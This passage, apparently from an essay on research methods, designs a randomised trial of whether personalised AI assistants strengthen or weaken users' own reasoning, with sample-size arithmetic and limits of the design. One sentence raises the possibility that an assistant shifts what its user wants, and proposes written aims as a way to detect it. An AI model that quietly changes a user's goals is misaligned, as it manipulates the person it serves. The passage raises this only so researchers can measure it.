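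The group without an assistant will also have practised for eight weeks, so a gap between the groups could just mean that the assistants' users learned less. Trattner would add a group that spends the time on something unrelated. If that group got 60 per cent right and the other groups all got 70, people would have learned as much with an assistant as by practising alone.

The new problems should differ from the practice ones by varying amounts, to show how far any learning transfers. Some could be further pairs of job offers. Others could replace the salary figures with comments from employees, and a few could involve a different decision, such as choosing a care home for a parent. For the main result, the researchers might decide in advance to measure whether participants can name the missing fact most likely to reverse a comparison. Markers shouldn't know which group each participant was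 in.

### Following up on regret

Regret is hard to interpret. People make peace with bad choices, and a sensible choice can turn out badly if the new employer goes bankrupt. Luck should affect randomly assigned groups about equally, so a difference in regret between them would probably not be due to luck. The researchers should ask participants whether they would make the same choice again, given only what they knew at the time.

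Researchers should then show participants the aims they wrote down at the start, explain how the assistant presented the options, and ask whether they still approve. These written aims also help researchers detect when an assistant has changed what its user wants, which a measure of regret could miss because the user might feel very little.

Testing whether an assistant augments its user takes more than one follow-up. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment in which a personalised AI conversation initially corrected misconceptions about psychology better than a textbook passage did. Two months later, both still did better than a neutral conversation. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that such differences can grow or shrink because the comparison group changes, so researchers have to follow up all the groups.

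After the last follow-up, the researchers can test how easy the personalised assistant is to correct and to leave. Users would correct a note they consider wrong and ask the same question several times to see whether the advice changes. A randomly chosen half would then go without the assistant for a month. The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as a serious loss, because giving up anything useful will usually cause some inconvenience.

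### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 70 per cent of people who practised alone pass the main item, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 60 per cent among users of an assistant. They use a two-sided 5 per cent test and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

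The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent test and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The square brackets contain the random variation in pass-or-fail results, and p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates:

n = 7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² = 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

A version of the formula that pools the two pass rates for the significance test gives 356. So the trial needs about 355 people per group, or 1,065 in all. If only 80 per cent return for the unaided test, the researchers must recruit about 444 per group.

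A ten-point fall is a reasonable guess, since Liu and colleagues found gaps of 17 and 6 points in their two fractions experiments. But the difference between the generic and personalised assistants could well be smaller, and detecting a fall from 70 to 65 per cent would take about 1,370 people per group. Testing all three pairs of groups also makes a false positive more likely, and a simple correction for that raises the original 355 people per group to about 470.

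A study that finds no significant difference in unaided performance could still have missed a loss. If 70 per cent passed in each of two groups of 355, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of about seven. Researchers who want to claim that ability didn't decline must decide in advance the largest loss they would ignore, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

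The calculation covers one item per person. Giving each person several items may reduce the number of people needed, but it's hard to predict by how much, because someone who passes one item is more likely to pass the next. Trattner recommends simulating the whole trial beforehand and warns that adding people can't fully make up for having too few different problems.

### What the trial would miss

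An eight-week trial is much shorter than the woman's two years and could miss a skill that fades slowly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, using records from a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It relies on differences in how easily students could use AI on particular problems and in whether anyone supervised them. Such records can reveal slow trends, but other causes are harder to rule out without random assignment.

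The trial assigns people an assistant but not a way of using it, so its main result would be only the average effect of having the assistant, including on people who hardly opened it. In the game study, people who thought aloud in at least 40 per cent of their messages later did better unaided than people who had never had AI. As with hints, researchers would have to assign thinking aloud at random to learn whether it helps.

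The company might update the model during the study, for example in week five. If both assistants changed together, the comparison would still be fair, but the result would describe a mixture of two versions. If the update changed only the memory system, it would affect one group and not the other. Researchers could keep the old version running, but nobody else may be using it by the time they publish. In either case, they should record the version and save the answers.

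A trial that assigns assistants to individuals can also miss harms that arise when many people use the same one. Moving to a cheap city may be good advice for one person, but if an assistant gives it to 100,000 people, prices there will rise. An assistant could also improve each person's reasoning while making them all reason alike. Researchers could test for these effects by assigning whole towns or workplaces to different assistants, but they would need many more people than in a trial of individuals, because members of a group tend to resemble one another.

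### Results that would count against each view

A trial can show that a condition for augmentation fails to protect what its defenders care about, though it can't refute a definition. The permissive view would look weaker if people with the personalised assistant did best on the imaginary offers but regretted their real choices more often than people without one. How well a person and the assistant performed together would then be a poor guide to whether the person got what they wanted.

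The view that augmentation requires a change in a person's own thinking would be weaker if users learned nothing they could apply alone, yet rejected planted errors, stood by their decisions and stopped using the assistant without difficulty. These users would have gained lasting benefits without the required change, and defenders of the view would have to explain what was missing.

This trial would be less able to provide evidence against the intelligibility view. Users who couldn't predict the assistant might catch as many errors as those who could because the two groups differ in other ways. A better test would be to show a random half of the users the assistant's aims, sources and reasons. If this didn't help them catch errors, or led them to accept more, intelligibility would seem to offer little protection, at least in the form tested.

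Trattner's protocol includes a comparison that could test the view that the user must remain the judge. One assistant gives its verdict first, while the other shows the evidence and waits for the user's judgment before giving the same verdict. Judging first would look like unnecessary work if people who saw the verdict first did as well unaided, caught as many errors and stood by their choices just as firmly after learning how the assistant had influenced them. Someone could still hold that a decision is worth more when it is one's own, and no questionnaire could prove them wrong, but the trial would give them some idea of how much extra work they were asking of people.
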